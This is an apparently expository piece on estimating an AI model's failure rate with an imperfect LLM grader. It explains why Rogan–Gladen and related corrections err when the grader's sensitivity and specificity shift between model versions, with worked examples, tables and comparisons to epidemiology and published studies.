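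| What stays the same as on the old model | Estimator that needs it | New model's failure rate |
|---|---|---:|
| Shares of failures and of acceptable outputs that the grader flags | Rogan–Gladen, adjusted classify-and-count, EM | 2.0% |
| Shares of flagged and of unflagged outputs that are failures | Average of the old probabilities | 3.2% |

When the failure rate changes, an imperfect grader like this one can't satisfy both rows. Using the raw count requires a third condition. Tasche (2016) found that the raw count can work if the classifier's total was right on the old data and the class shares have hardly changed since.

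People label an output by reading it, so the same text should get the same label whichever model wrote it. Covariate shift therefore seems to suit language models better. But the average of the old probabilities is correct only if the grader's probability is right for each output, including kinds of output that the old model seldom wrote. A yes-or-no verdict is too coarse to give such a probability. Even with Se and Sp unchanged, the 70.3% falls to 47.9% on the new model.

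### Checking the assumption without new labels

Under label shift, any classifier that does better than chance should give the same corrected rate, apart from sampling error. Tasche notes that significantly different results from different classifiers could therefore mean the assumption is wrong. A developer could run two graders on the new model, correct each count with that grader's own error rates, and compare the corrected rates.

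In the earlier case, the new model really fails 4% of the time, but sensitivity has fallen to 0.46, so the corrected rate is still 2%. This would happen if half of the failures were of a new kind that the grader flags no more often than acceptable outputs. Suppose a second grader, with Se = 0.80 and Sp = 0.99, detects the new kind as well as the old. It flags 4.16% of outputs, which gives a corrected rate of 4%, and the difference between the two corrected rates reveals the problem. If the second grader also missed the new kind, it would flag 2.58% and its corrected rate would be 2% too. Graders built on similar language models may well miss the same failures, so agreement between them is weak evidence that the corrected rate is right. Disagreement can also mislead, because with a calibration set of 500 outputs, chance alone could easily produce a gap of a percentage point.

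The patent *Computing a Count of Cases in a Class* covers a procedure that also computes several adjusted counts. It discards those whose TPR and FPR are close together, because the correction is unstable there, and takes the median or average of the rest. This makes the estimate more stable, but a developer who reports only the median leaves out any disagreement among the counts, which would have served as a warning.

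Vaz and colleagues devised a formal test for graders that give continuous scores. If weak prior shift holds, the scores on the new data must be a blend of the scores of old failures and old acceptable outputs. A cluster of middling scores that neither group had before would show that the assumption fails. The test can detect very little with a yes-or-no grader, because any flagged rate between 2% and 90% is a possible blend for the grader in the example.

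Vaz and colleagues point out that the test can also pass when the condition is false. This happens with the new kind of failure in the example above. Its scores look just like those of acceptable outputs, so the new data are still a perfect blend, but the blend has half as many failures as there really are.

Lipton and colleagues suggest comparing the outputs themselves instead of their scores. The old outputs are weighted so that the classes have their estimated new shares, and a test then checks whether the new outputs look like the weighted old ones. Outputs from a new language model would almost always fail this test because their style and length differ. That would refute label shift without showing whether the grader's error rates had changed.

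### Label shift in a model update

If label shift held for a model update that cut failures from 500 to 200, the 200 would be like a random sample of the old 500. They would have the same mix of topics, wording and subtlety, so the grader would still catch 90% of them, or 180. The new model's acceptable outputs would also have to be of the same kind as the old model's, which matters more for the corrected rate when failures are rare.

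Label shift is plausible in medicine because a disease causes its symptoms, so an outbreak can multiply the cases without changing what each case looks like. Tasche recommends assuming label shift when the class causes the features, as do Lipton and colleagues. A human label doesn't cause a model's output, because the reader assigns it afterwards. One could treat a lasting tendency in the model as the disease and its failures as the symptoms, but training a new version may change that tendency.

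The assumption is more plausible when the model stays the same and only its use changes. If more users ask for harmful instructions but ask in the same ways as before, the model's failures should become more common without looking very different. Forman's monthly article counts are closer to this case than to a model update.

Developers train a model not to repeat the failures they find, so the failures they remove aren't a random sample. If they use the same grader to find them, the failures it misses are the most likely to remain. Suppose the grader had flagged all 300 of the failures that disappear. Then it had flagged 150 of the 200 that remain, so its sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.75 on the new model, even though the grader and the remaining failures are unchanged.

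## How far the correction errs when the grader's error rates change

If the grader's sensitivity falls from 0.90 on the old model to 0.75 on the new one, a correction that still uses 0.90 gives the wrong failure rate for the new model. Simple algebra gives the exact size of the error, which depends on how often the new model fails, how much each of the grader's error rates has changed, and how good the grader was on the old model.

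### Deriving the error

Write Se₀ and Sp₀ for the error rates measured on the old model, and Se₁ and Sp₁ for the grader's actual rates on the new model's outputs. If the new model's true failure rate is π, the grader flags

p = π·Se₁ + (1 − π)(1 − Sp₁)

The developer doesn't know Se₁ and Sp₁, so the correction uses the old values, with J₀ = Se₀ + Sp₀ − 1:

corrected rate = (p + Sp₀ − 1) / J₀

If the old rates still held, the grader would flag π·Se₀ + (1 − π)(1 − Sp₀) of the outputs, and the correction would return exactly π. Any difference between this expected flagged rate and the actual one goes straight into the corrected rate, divided by J₀. Subtracting one flagged rate from the other gives

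corrected rate − π = [π(Se₁ − Se₀) + (1 − π)(Sp₀ − Sp₁)] / J₀

The term with π covers failures. If sensitivity has fallen, the grader flags fewer failures than the old rates predict, which lowers the corrected failure rate. The term with 1 − π covers acceptable outputs. If specificity has fallen, the grader wrongly flags more of these outputs, and the correction counts the extra flags as failures. Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2027) derive the same formula in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, for the case where a language model judges whether an agent completed a task.

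Dividing by J₀ enlarges this error, just as it enlarges errors in the flagged rate, so the same change causes a larger error when the grader was weak on the old model. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, simulated comparisons of two models that were corrected with one shared set of error rates. When the grader's J was 0.3 on one model and 0.6 on the other, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than the raw one, and its intervals contained the truth less often.

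J₀ was measured on the old model, so the corrected failure rate can be far off even when the grader does better on the new model. Suppose the new model's outputs are so easy to judge that the grader makes no mistakes and flags exactly the 2% that fail. The correction still subtracts two percentage points for the false flags the grader made on the old model, so the developer reports a failure rate of zero.

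The two terms cancel if

π(Se₁ − Se₀) = (1 − π)(Sp₁ − Sp₀)

Changes in sensitivity and specificity can cancel out only if both move in the same direction. For example, if sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.75 on a model that fails 2% of the time, the corrected rate will still be right if specificity falls from 0.98 to about 0.977. In 10,000 outputs, the grader would then miss 30 more failures and wrongly flag about 30 more acceptable outputs, leaving the total number of flagged outputs about the same.

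A developer can't count on changes in sensitivity and specificity to cancel out in the corrected rate. A grader roughly flags outputs that look worse than some cut-off, so the two may well move in opposite directions. If a new model writes more carefully and all its outputs look better, the grader will flag fewer of its failures and fewer of its acceptable outputs. Sensitivity then falls and specificity rises, and both changes lower the corrected rate.

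### How training changes sensitivity

Even an unchanged grader can lose sensitivity when training changes the mix of failures. Suppose the old model failed blatantly on 4% of its outputs and subtly on another 1%, and the grader caught all of the blatant failures and half of the subtle ones. Training then removes three quarters of the blatant failures and none of the subtle ones.

| Per 10,000 outputs | Old model | New model |
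|---|---:|---:|
| Blatant failures, all caught | 400 | 100 |
| Subtle failures, half caught | 100 | 100 |
| All failures | 500 | 200 |
| Failures caught | 450 | 150 |
| Sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The grader detects each kind of failure at the same rate as before, but its overall sensitivity falls because subtle failures now make up half of all failures, up from a fifth. With specificity still at 0.98, it flags 3.46% of the new model's outputs, and the corrected failure rate is (0.0346 − 0.02)/0.88, or 1.7%. The developer therefore reports that failures fell by two thirds, when they actually fell by 60%.

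If the next round of training removes the remaining blatant failures, the model fails 1% of the time and sensitivity is 0.50. The corrected rate is then 0.55%, little more than half the true rate. Each round of training that removes only the failures the grader can detect lowers its sensitivity further below the old value used in the correction.

Ameur and colleagues give a general expression for this effect. Each kind of failure has a ratio, which is its share of new failures divided by its share of old ones. The change in sensitivity equals the covariance, across the old failures, between this ratio and the grader's chance of catching that kind. Here the ratio is 0.5/0.8, or 0.625, for blatant failures and 0.5/0.2, or 2.5, for subtle ones. The average product of ratio and catch rate is 0.8 × 0.625 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.5 × 0.5, or 0.75. Subtracting the product of their averages, 1 × 0.90, gives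 a covariance of −0.15. If the grader caught both kinds equally often, the covariance would be zero and the change in mixture would not affect sensitivity.

Running the grader several times and taking a majority vote doesn't reliably help. Ameur and colleagues point out that voting makes a grader more accurate on outputs it usually gets right and less accurate on those it usually gets wrong. If a single run catches a subtle failure 30% of the time, a majority of three independent runs catches it only 22% of the time. Between the two models, sensitivity would fall by 0.21 with single runs and by about 0.24 with voting.

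### Specificity matters more when failures are rare

The mixture of acceptable outputs can change too. In the earlier three-class example, specificity was 0.98 when 40% of the acceptable outputs were refusals, which the grader judges more accurately than safe answers. For a new model, specificity would be 0.97 if none of the acceptable outputs were refusals, 0.99 if 80% were, and 0.995 if all were.

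The table shows how the correction performs on a new model with a true failure rate of 2% when the developer uses the old rates, Se₀ = 0.90 and Sp₀ = 0.98.

| Sensitivity on new model | Specificity on new model | Flagged rate | Corrected rate |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.90 | 0.98 | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.75 | 0.98 | 3.5% | 1.7% |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 4.7% | 3.1% |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.8% | 0.9% |
| 0.75 | 0.99 | 2.5% | 0.5% |
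| 0.75 | 0.995 | 2.0% | about 0% |

Losing 15 points of sensitivity moves the corrected rate by 0.34 points, while losing one point of specificity moves it by 1.11 points. At this failure rate, specificity applies to 49 times as many outputs as sensitivity, so one point of it has the same effect as 49 points of sensitivity. The ratio is (1 − π)/π, where π is the model's failure rate, so it falls to 19 for a model that fails 5% of the time and to 1 for a model that fails half the time.

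As models improve, a given drop in the grader's specificity causes a larger relative error in the corrected failure rate, while a given drop in sensitivity causes the same relative error. If specificity stays at 0.98, a fall in sensitivity from 0.90 to 0.75 makes the corrected rate 17% too low, whatever the true rate is. If sensitivity stays at 0.90, a fall in specificity from 0.98 to 0.97 adds about 1.1 percentage points at any low failure rate, which overstates a 5% rate by about a fifth but turns a 0.5% rate into 1.6%. A developer whose models fail very rarely would therefore need to know specificity to within a small fraction of a percentage point.

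Large losses of sensitivity are still dangerous, as in the earlier case where a model appeared to fail 2% of the time but actually failed 4%. The failures a grader misses may also be more harmful than those it catches, and a difference in rates doesn't show that.

In the last three rows of the table, the raw flagged rate is closer to the truth than the corrected rate. In the bottom row, the raw rate is almost exactly right because the grader's remaining false flags are about as numerous as the failures it misses. The correction removes nearly every failure from the count. With sensitivity at 0.90, the raw rate is the better estimate once specificity rises above about 98.8%. Correcting with the old rates is safer when specificity has stayed the same or fallen, but the developer can't tell from the flags whether it has.

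An error of this size can also change which model looks better. Ameur and colleagues show that two models swap places in the ranking when the errors in their corrected rates differ by more than their true failure rates do, in the direction that favours the worse model. Suppose the new model fails 6% of the time and the old one 5%, but the grader's specificity on the new model is 0.99. The new model's corrected rate is then 4.9%, and the developer wrongly reports a small improvement.

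### More data narrow the interval around the wrong value

Grading more outputs reduces sampling error but not this error. The next table gives 95% intervals for the same new model, whose true failure rate is 2%. The calculation assumes that the old error rates are known exactly and that the flagged rate equals its average value.

| Outputs graded | Interval if Se is 0.75 and Sp is 0.98 | Interval if Se is 0.75 and Sp is 0.99 |
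|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.4% to 2.9% | 0% to 1.6% |
| 10,000 | 1.3% to 2.1% | 0.2% to 0.9% |
| 100,000 | 1.5% to 1.8% | 0.4% to 0.7% |

When only sensitivity has changed, the interval still contains 2% with 10,000 outputs but not with 100,000. When specificity has changed as well, even the widest interval excludes the true failure rate.

More human labels on the old model's outputs have the same effect. In the second case, with 10,000 graded outputs and the earlier calibration set of 400 acceptable outputs and 100 failures, the interval's upper end is 2.1% once it includes the uncertainty in the old error rates, so it just contains the true failure rate. With ten times as many old labels, the upper end is 1.1%, and the interval misses the true rate. The extra labels make the estimates of Se₀ and Sp₀ more precise, but the grader's sensitivity and specificity are different on the new model.

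Ameur and colleagues tested this on a partly simulated benchmark of four agents whose work differed in ways that affected the judge's accuracy. They gave the correction the judge's exact average error rates on the calibration data, so the results include no error from estimating those rates. The corrected success rates were still off by 16.8 percentage points on average. Intervals meant to contain the true rate 95% of the time contained it 1.6% of the time, and the correction never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 runs. The size of these errors depends on the benchmark's design, so real agents could give smaller or larger ones. But the algebra implies very low coverage whenever the error is much larger than the width of the interval.

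### Changing error rates in epidemiology

Epidemiologists call misclassification differential when a test's error rates vary between groups of people. Edwards, Cole and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Differential Outcome Misclassification Matter for Estimating Prevalence?*, asked when this biases an estimate for a whole population. They simulated data in five ways and compared three estimates of prevalence. One ignored the test's errors, one used a single sensitivity and specificity for everyone, and one let the error rates differ between groups. They estimated prevalence both in the study sample and in a separate target population, using different sources of validation data.

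Using a single pair of error rates gave little bias when the validation data had the same mix of people as the target population, even if the test worked better for some groups than for others. When the mix differed, the estimates were biased. Letting the error rates vary by group gave little bias in every scenario, but the estimates varied more when some groups had few people in the validation study.

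This agrees with the example of blatant and subtle failures, where a sensitivity of 0.90 is the right average for the old model even though the grader catches one kind of failure twice as often as the other. The 0.90 becomes wrong only when the proportions of the two kinds change. People who labelled a random sample of the new model's outputs would find a sensitivity near 0.75, even if they didn't know there were two kinds of failure.

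Similar changes occur in real health data. *Are we validly assessing major depression disorder risk and associated factors* concerns a short depression questionnaire, given to mothers in home-visiting programmes, whose sensitivity and specificity differed before and after birth. In earlier work, the same researchers found considerable bias in estimated prevalence when they ignored this difference, and almost no bias when they used separate error rates for the two periods. The questions were the same in both periods, much as a grader stays the same between two models.

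Changes in error rates can be particularly harmful to comparisons over time. *A twenty-first century perspective on concepts of modern epidemiology* re-examines figures from Ignaz Semmelweis, the nineteenth-century physician who studied deadly infections among women after childbirth. He used deaths from all causes to measure deaths from infection, so his count had perfect sensitivity but imperfect specificity. The death rate fell by 8.0 percentage points between two periods. Across the many specificities tried for each period, the corrected difference changed markedly only when specificity differed between the periods. It then ranged from a fall of 8.9 points to a rise of 1.0. These cases are hypothetical, since Semmelweis gave no evidence that specificity had changed, but they show that an unnoticed change in specificity could, in principle, account for even a large measured improvement.

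### Adjusted counting when more than the class shares change

Most tests of adjusted classify-and-count have used label shift, in which only the share of each class changes. González, Moreo and Sebastiani (2023), in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift*, also tested it under other kinds of change. They trained classifiers on 5,000 Amazon reviews of books and electronics to recognise favourable ones, then estimated the share of favourable reviews in samples of 500.

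Under label shift, the correction worked as the theory predicts. When the share of favourable reviews differed by about 50 percentage points between training and test data, the raw count was off by about 17 points on average and the adjusted count by about 9. The adjusted count's largest errors came from training sets in which one class made up only 2% of the reviews. In 46 of the 100 worst cases, the estimate of J was below 0.05.

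González and colleagues then changed the mixture of books and electronics. The table gives the average error in percentage points for classifiers trained on equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable reviews.

| Favourable reviews in test data | Products in training and test data | Raw count | Adjusted count |
|---:|---|---:|---:|
| 50% | Same mixture | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 50% | Books, then electronics | 7.0 | 9.0 |
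| 50% | Electronics, then books | 10.7 | 14.7 |
| 25% | Same mixture | 7.7 | 1.8 |
| 25% | Books, then electronics | 19.4 | 16.8 |
| 25% | Electronics, then books | 2.9 | 6.9 |

When favourable reviews became rarer but the mixture of products stayed the same, the correction cut the error from 7.7 points to 1.8. When the products changed completely, most of this advantage disappeared, and in one direction the correction made the estimate worse. When the share of favourable reviews stayed at 50%, the adjusted count was less accurate than the raw count for every mixture tested. Smaller changes in the mixture reduced the correction's benefit much less. When the share fell to 25% and the proportion of books differed by half between training and test data, the adjusted count was off by 2.2 or 3.5 points, depending on the direction, and the raw count by 7.0 or 9.7.

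Another of their experiments closely resembles the example of blatant and subtle failures. Two thirds of the favourable reviews in the training data were about books and one third about electronics. The researchers then varied the number of favourable book reviews in the test data and kept the other proportions the same. The lowest setting had no favourable book reviews, just as training might remove every blatant failure. The classifier had trained on fewer favourable reviews of electronics than of books and missed them more often, so its sensitivity fell.

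All the methods that adjust for changed class shares did worse here than under plain label shift, and González and colleagues conclude that the adjustment "can become detrimental". The raw count did better than under label shift, because it was too high when favourable reviews became rare and the extra misses brought it down towards the truth. Likewise, in the running example, the fall in sensitivity moves the flagged rate from 3.76% to 3.46%, closer to the true 2%. In both cases the extra misses happened to offset part of an overcount, so the improvement is not evidence that the raw count is a good method.

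They also changed which star ratings counted as favourable. All the methods did worse as the definition moved further from the one used in training. A developer creates a similar problem by revising the policy that defines a failure, because the grader's old error rates then refer to a different set of failures. If people relabelled the old outputs under the new policy, that would fix this part of the problem.

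These experiments used simple classifiers based on word frequencies, and favourable reviews made up at least a quarter of the test data whenever the products changed. When a class is this common, sensitivity matters far more than it does for a model that fails 2% of the time. The experiments are therefore better evidence that changed mixtures can make a correction badly wrong than of how large the error will be for a language-model grader.

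### Tuberculosis detectors in new hospitals

A medical example shows how far error rates can change when the detector stays the same. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026) tested four models that give a chest X-ray a score for tuberculosis. They set each model's threshold for counting an image as tuberculosis so that the model caught 95% of cases in TBX11K, a large collection of X-rays. They then applied each model's threshold, unchanged, to four other sets of images.

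Sensitivity stayed at 95% or more in only four of the 16 transfers. Two of those four involved a general-purpose model that classed nearly every image as tuberculosis, so its high sensitivity meant little. But the count of four in 16 exaggerates how much sensitivity changed, because nine of the 12 transfers that fell short had confidence intervals that included 95%, and the lowest sensitivity was 85.4%.

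Specificity changed much more. One of the specialised models, CheXficient, correctly identified 17% of tuberculosis-free images in the original collection and 86% in a set from Montgomery. Half of the tuberculosis-free people in the original collection had another illness, while those in the Montgomery set all had normal X-rays. In a separate comparison, when Akhtar and colleagues kept the same tuberculosis images but replaced the healthy people with sick people who didn't have tuberculosis, all four models became worse at telling who had it. A grader may have the same difficulty with acceptable outputs that resemble failures, such as an answer that discusses an illegal drug to discourage its use.

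The audit did not estimate prevalence, but its published error rates let us calculate what a transported correction would have given. The table shows this calculation for MedSigLIP, another of the medical models. Its original sensitivity and specificity were 0.950 and 0.478, so J₀ was 0.428.

| Image set | Sensitivity | Specificity | True share with tuberculosis | Corrected share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
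| TBX11K, held-out images | 0.920 | 0.484 | 11.1% | 9.1% |
| VinDr-CXR | 0.939 | 0.419 | 5.5% | 18.4% |
| Shenzhen | 0.872 | 0.745 | 50.8% | 10.8% |
| Montgomery | 0.914 | 0.938 | 42.0% | −23.8% |

The correction is reasonably accurate on held-out images from the same collection and badly wrong on the other three sets. Someone without labels could detect the error only for Montgomery, where the estimate is impossible. The 18.4% estimate for VinDr-CXR, a set from two Vietnamese hospitals, looks plausible but is more than three times the true share.

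The mix of healthy and sick people can't easily explain the VinDr-CXR result. Most of its images show no abnormality, which should have made specificity higher than in the original collection, but it was lower. Images of the same broad kind probably also differed between hospitals in ways that affected the model. A correction that adjusts only for the mix would not account for those differences.

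Akhtar and colleagues also chose thresholds for 95% specificity, and these carried over better, with 11 of 16 transfers meeting the target. But a threshold can meet the target and still make the correction inaccurate. At this threshold, MedSigLIP's specificity rose only from 0.950 to 0.961 on VinDr-CXR, and its sensitivity fell from 0.272 to 0.244. The model flagged 5.0% of the images, close to the true rate of 5.5%. Because J₀ was only 0.222, however, correcting with the original error rates would have given about 0.1%.

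## The correction applied to language-model graders, November 2025 to January 2026

In November 2025, Lee and colleagues applied the Rogan–Gladen correction to language models that judge other models' answers. In the abstract of the ICML 2026 version, they write that their method "remains unbiased under distribution shift between the test and calibration datasets". This is true of only one kind of shift, and their experiments don't test the kind that a model update is likely to cause. Their results therefore don't show that a developer can safely correct a new model's failure rate with the grader's error rates on an old model.

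### Dividing the labels between failures and acceptable outputs

Lee and colleagues estimate Se and Sp from a calibration set and put the estimates into the Rogan–Gladen formula. They also give a rule for dividing a fixed number of human labels between m1 failures and m0 acceptable outputs. With failure as the positive class, the interval is shortest when

m1/m0 ≈ p/(1 − p) · √[(1 − Se)/(1 − Sp)]

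The rule assigns more labels to the more common class and to the class that the grader misjudges more often. Sensitivity and specificity are unknown at the start, so people first label a pilot sample, such as ten outputs of each class, and the rule uses rough estimates from that sample.

For the new model in the running example, with p = 3.76%, the rule divides 500 labels into about 40 failures and 460 acceptable outputs. If the grader also runs on 10,000 outputs, the standard error of the corrected rate is 0.77 percentage points, compared with 1.01 for an even split. A random sample of 500 outputs from the old model would contain about 25 failures and give about the same standard error as the rule. When failures are this rare, a developer gains little from searching for extra failures to label, provided that the grader's old error rates still apply.

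### A simulation and a test on real votes

Lee and colleagues tested the method by simulating a grader with Se = 0.7 and Sp = 0.9. Each run had 1,000 test outputs and 200 calibration outputs, and they did 10,000 runs at each of 21 true rates between 0% and 100%. Intervals around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few settings. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at every setting.

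These intervals can still be too wide to be useful. At a failure rate of 5%, with the calibration set split evenly, a typical interval would run from zero to about 14%. Lee and colleagues also prove that, if Se and Sp both equal q, about 2q/(2q − 1)² labels are enough to make the corrected rate less biased than the raw one. For a grader with q = 0.6, this is only 30 labels, but with that many the variance formula gives a standard error of about 45 percentage points for a model that fails half the time.

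Lee and colleagues also tested the correction on real data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They used GPT-4.1-mini as the judge to estimate six models' win rates. They randomly split each model's human-labelled comparisons, using 10% for calibration and 90% for testing, and repeated this 100 times. The correction brought the average error close to zero for all six models. The 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits and were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

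The correction didn't always improve the ranking of the six models. With Gemini 3 Flash as the judge, the raw win rates never matched the full ranking from human votes, while the corrected ones did in 37% of splits. With GPT-4.1, the raw win rates matched the human ranking in 86% of splits and the corrected ones in only 46%. GPT-4.1's raw ranking was already nearly right, so the correction mostly added noise from the small calibration set. When 40% of the comparisons were used for calibration, the corrected ranking matched 75% of the time and the raw one 61%.

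### Five estimators and their assumptions

Lee and colleagues compare the Rogan–Gladen correction with four other ways of estimating a true rate. One is prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023. It adds to the flagged rate the average gap between human labels and grader verdicts on a labelled sample:

PPI estimate = p + (share of failures in the labelled sample − share of flags in the labelled sample)

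PPI normally uses a random sample of the outputs under test, so the gap is right on average whatever mistakes the grader makes. If a developer uses the old model's calibration set instead, the gap is 5% − 6.4%, or −1.4 points, and the estimate for the new model is 3.76% − 1.4%, or about 2.4%.

The table shows all five estimators applied to the new model, using labels from the old one. The true failure rate is 2%, and the grader's sensitivity and specificity have not changed.

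| Estimator | What must hold | Estimate for the new model |
|---|---|---:|
| Raw flagged rate | The grader flags as many outputs as fail | 3.8% |
| Old labels alone | Both models fail equally often | 5.0% |
| PPI with old labels | The average gap between labels and verdicts is the same for both models | 2.4% |
| Conditional calibration | The shares of flagged and of unflagged outputs that are failures are the same for both models | 3.2% |
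| Rogan–Gladen | Se and Sp are the same for both models | 2.0% |

Conditional calibration is the average of the old probabilities from the discussion of covariate shift.

Lee and colleagues argue that the three middle assumptions fail as soon as the failure rate π changes, even if the grader behaves the same way. For PPI, the gap equals π(1 − Se) − (1 − π)(1 − Sp), which depends on π. The shares in conditional calibration also depend on π, through Bayes' rule. Only the Rogan–Gladen correction uses quantities that don't depend on π.

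They illustrate this with a second simulation of the same grader. The true rate is always 50% in the test data but varies from 25% to 75% in the calibration data. At the two ends of this range, the bias is 10 points for PPI, 16 to 18 for conditional calibration and 25 for the old labels alone. The Rogan–Gladen correction stays unbiased throughout.

### The shift that the claim covers

In the simulation, Lee and colleagues drew the grader's verdicts in both datasets with the same sensitivity and specificity, so the correction had the right error rates by construction and the result could hardly have turned out differently. In the Chatbot Arena test, the calibration set was a random tenth of the same model's comparisons, so the grader's error rates could differ between that set and the rest only by chance. Neither experiment used error rates from one model to correct the results for another.

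They argue that error rates stay constant because developers use the same judge with the same instructions on both datasets. But the judge can still lose sensitivity when the mix of failures changes, as in the example of blatant and subtle failures.

Lee and colleagues concede in an appendix that the assumption may be violated if response length, style or prompt type affects the judge differently across datasets. They suggest estimating separate error rates for groups such as short and long answers. New models often differ from old ones in these ways, so this is the main difficulty in reusing error rates, and the abstract should state it next to the claim.

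The next table repeats the comparison for two earlier cases in which the grader's error rates change. The new model still fails 2% of the time, and all the labels still come from the old model.

| Estimator | Se 0.90, Sp 0.98 (unchanged) | Se 0.75, Sp 0.99 | Se 0.90, Sp 0.97 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Raw flagged rate | 3.8% | 2.5% | 4.7% |
| Old labels alone | 5.0% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| PPI with old labels | 2.4% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
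| Conditional calibration | 3.2% | 2.3% | 3.8% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 2.0% | 0.5% | 3.1% |

None of the five estimators is reliably accurate. In the middle case, Rogan–Gladen is less accurate than every estimator except the old labels alone. In the last case it is the most accurate, but still more than a point too high.

One extra percentage point of flags raises the Rogan–Gladen estimate by 1.14 points, compared with 1 point for PPI and 0.70 for conditional calibration. The Rogan–Gladen estimate is therefore distorted most when the extra flags come from a change in how the grader errs.

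### When human labels alone are more precise

A developer who can pay for human labels on the new model might not need the grader at all. Lee and colleagues compare two uses of m labels on random outputs of the model under test. People's labels alone estimate the failure rate with a variance of π(1 − π)/m. Alternatively, the labelled outputs can serve as a calibration set while the grader runs on an unlimited number of other outputs. If Se and Sp both equal q, the corrected rate then has a variance of about q(1 − q)/[(2q − 1)²m]. The number of labels cancels, so the correction is at least as precise only if

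π(1 − π) ≥ q(1 − q)/(2q − 1)²

For q = 0.98, the right side is 0.0213, so human labels alone have lower variance when the failure rate is below about 2.2%. The threshold is about 17% for q = 0.90 and 1% for q = 0.99. There is a matching threshold at the top of the scale, where nearly every output fails. If q is below about 0.85, the correction is never more precise than human labels alone. For accurate graders, the lower threshold is only slightly above 1 − q, so the correction reduces variance roughly when failures are more common than the grader's mistakes. In safety evaluations, they often aren't.

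The grader in the running example has a different sensitivity and specificity, and its threshold is 2.9%. For the new model, which fails 2% of the time, 500 human labels alone give a standard error of 0.63 points. The correction with the same 500 labels gives a standard error of 0.74 points, even with unlimited grading.

Lee and colleagues tested seven current judges on Chatbot Arena comparisons that involved an old model, Alpaca-13B. None was accurate enough for the correction to beat human labels at any true rate, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough when estimating GPT-4's win rate. Agreeing with people about which of two answers is better may well be harder than spotting a clear failure, so these results don't rule out better graders for safety tests.

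The condition compares two uses of new labels, so it doesn't apply to a developer who only reuses old ones.

### More precise estimators

Chen, Lu and colleagues compared the Rogan–Gladen correction with several versions of PPI in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (January 2026). They assumed that people label a random subset of the same data that the grader judges. Under this assumption, they proved that PPI has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples unless the grader is perfect.

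Plain PPI isn't the best available. A tuned version called PPI++ gives the grader's verdicts a weight λ:

estimate = share of failures in the labelled sample + λ · (p − share of flags in the labelled sample)

Setting λ to 0 uses human labels alone, and setting it to 1 gives PPI. When the grader has judged an unlimited number of outputs, the best λ is the failure rate among flagged outputs minus the failure rate among unflagged outputs. For the new model this is 0.479 − 0.002, or about 0.48, so each extra flag counts as about half a failure.

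Chen and colleagues' variance formulas give the following standard errors for the new model, with 500 labels on its own outputs and unlimited grading.

| Estimator | Standard error, percentage points |
|---|---:|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.74 |
| PPI | 0.65 |
| Human labels alone | 0.63 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 0.48 |

Matching PPI++ with human labels alone would take about 860 labels. So Lee and colleagues' condition shows when the Rogan–Gladen correction wastes labels, but the grader can still be useful in those cases. With the best λ, PPI++ can't have a higher variance than human labels alone in large samples, because λ can always be set to 0, which uses only the human labels.

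Chen and colleagues also derived an efficient estimator, which has the lowest variance possible in large samples under their assumptions. It uses the labelled sample to estimate how likely flagged and unflagged outputs are to be failures, then averages these probabilities over all the outputs. For yes-or-no verdicts, it is as precise in large samples as PPI++ with the best λ and as maximum likelihood, which fits π, Se and Sp to all the data at once.

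Their simulations had 2,000 outputs each, of which people labelled 1%, 5% or 10%. The true rate ranged from 10% to 90%, and Se and Sp were each 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. Over 1,000 runs per setting, all the corrected methods produced 90% intervals with roughly the intended coverage, though Rogan–Gladen's intervals contained the true rate too often when few outputs were labelled. When Se and Sp were equal, Rogan–Gladen's intervals were 3 to 15 times as wide as those of PPI++ and the efficient estimator. The ratios were this large because the graders were weak, with J between 0.2 and 0.6. For the much better grader in the running example, Rogan–Gladen's standard error is only about 1.5 times that of PPI++.

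Chen and colleagues repeated the comparison on Chatbot Arena votes between Claude Opus 4 and each of three other models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair and human labels on a random tenth. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 served as judges. Over 1,000 random splits, 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide for maximum likelihood, PPI++ and the efficient estimator, 35 to 44 for PPI, and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. The paper did not report intervals from the human labels alone. A standard 90% interval from 41 to 49 labels would be about 23 to 26 points wide, so judges this weak seem to have added little or no precision.

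*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, the conference version, describes the PPI approach in its lay summary as "often, though not always" more reliable for the same number of labels.

### Why precision doesn't settle the question of reuse

Chen and colleagues' ranking supports replacing Rogan–Gladen with an efficient estimator when the labels come from the model under test, but it does not apply when they come from an older model.

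Rogan–Gladen is less precise because it uses the labels only to measure Se and Sp. A random labelled sample also gives a direct estimate of the model's failure rate, which PPI++ and the efficient estimator use as well. But if the labelled outputs come from the old model, this is an estimate of the old model's failure rate, and using it pulls the new model's estimate towards the old rate.

With yes-or-no verdicts, the efficient estimator is essentially the conditional calibration that Lee and colleagues found to be biased, except that it also averages over the labelled outputs. It is therefore the most precise estimator available when the labels come from the new model, but it gives 3.2% instead of 2% when they come from the old one. Maximum likelihood can allow the two models to have different failure rates, but its estimate for the new model is then the Rogan–Gladen estimate, provided that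 estimate lies between 0% and 100%.

Chen and colleagues leave to future work both changes in how common each class is and systematic differences in response style between the calibration and test sets. Their Chatbot Arena results hint at how much a judge's error rates can depend on which models it compares. When people preferred Claude's opponent, GPT-4o-mini, acting as the judge, agreed with them 74% of the time if the opponent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only 44% of the time if it was Qwen3-235B. When people preferred Claude, it agreed with them 69% and 70% of the time, respectively.

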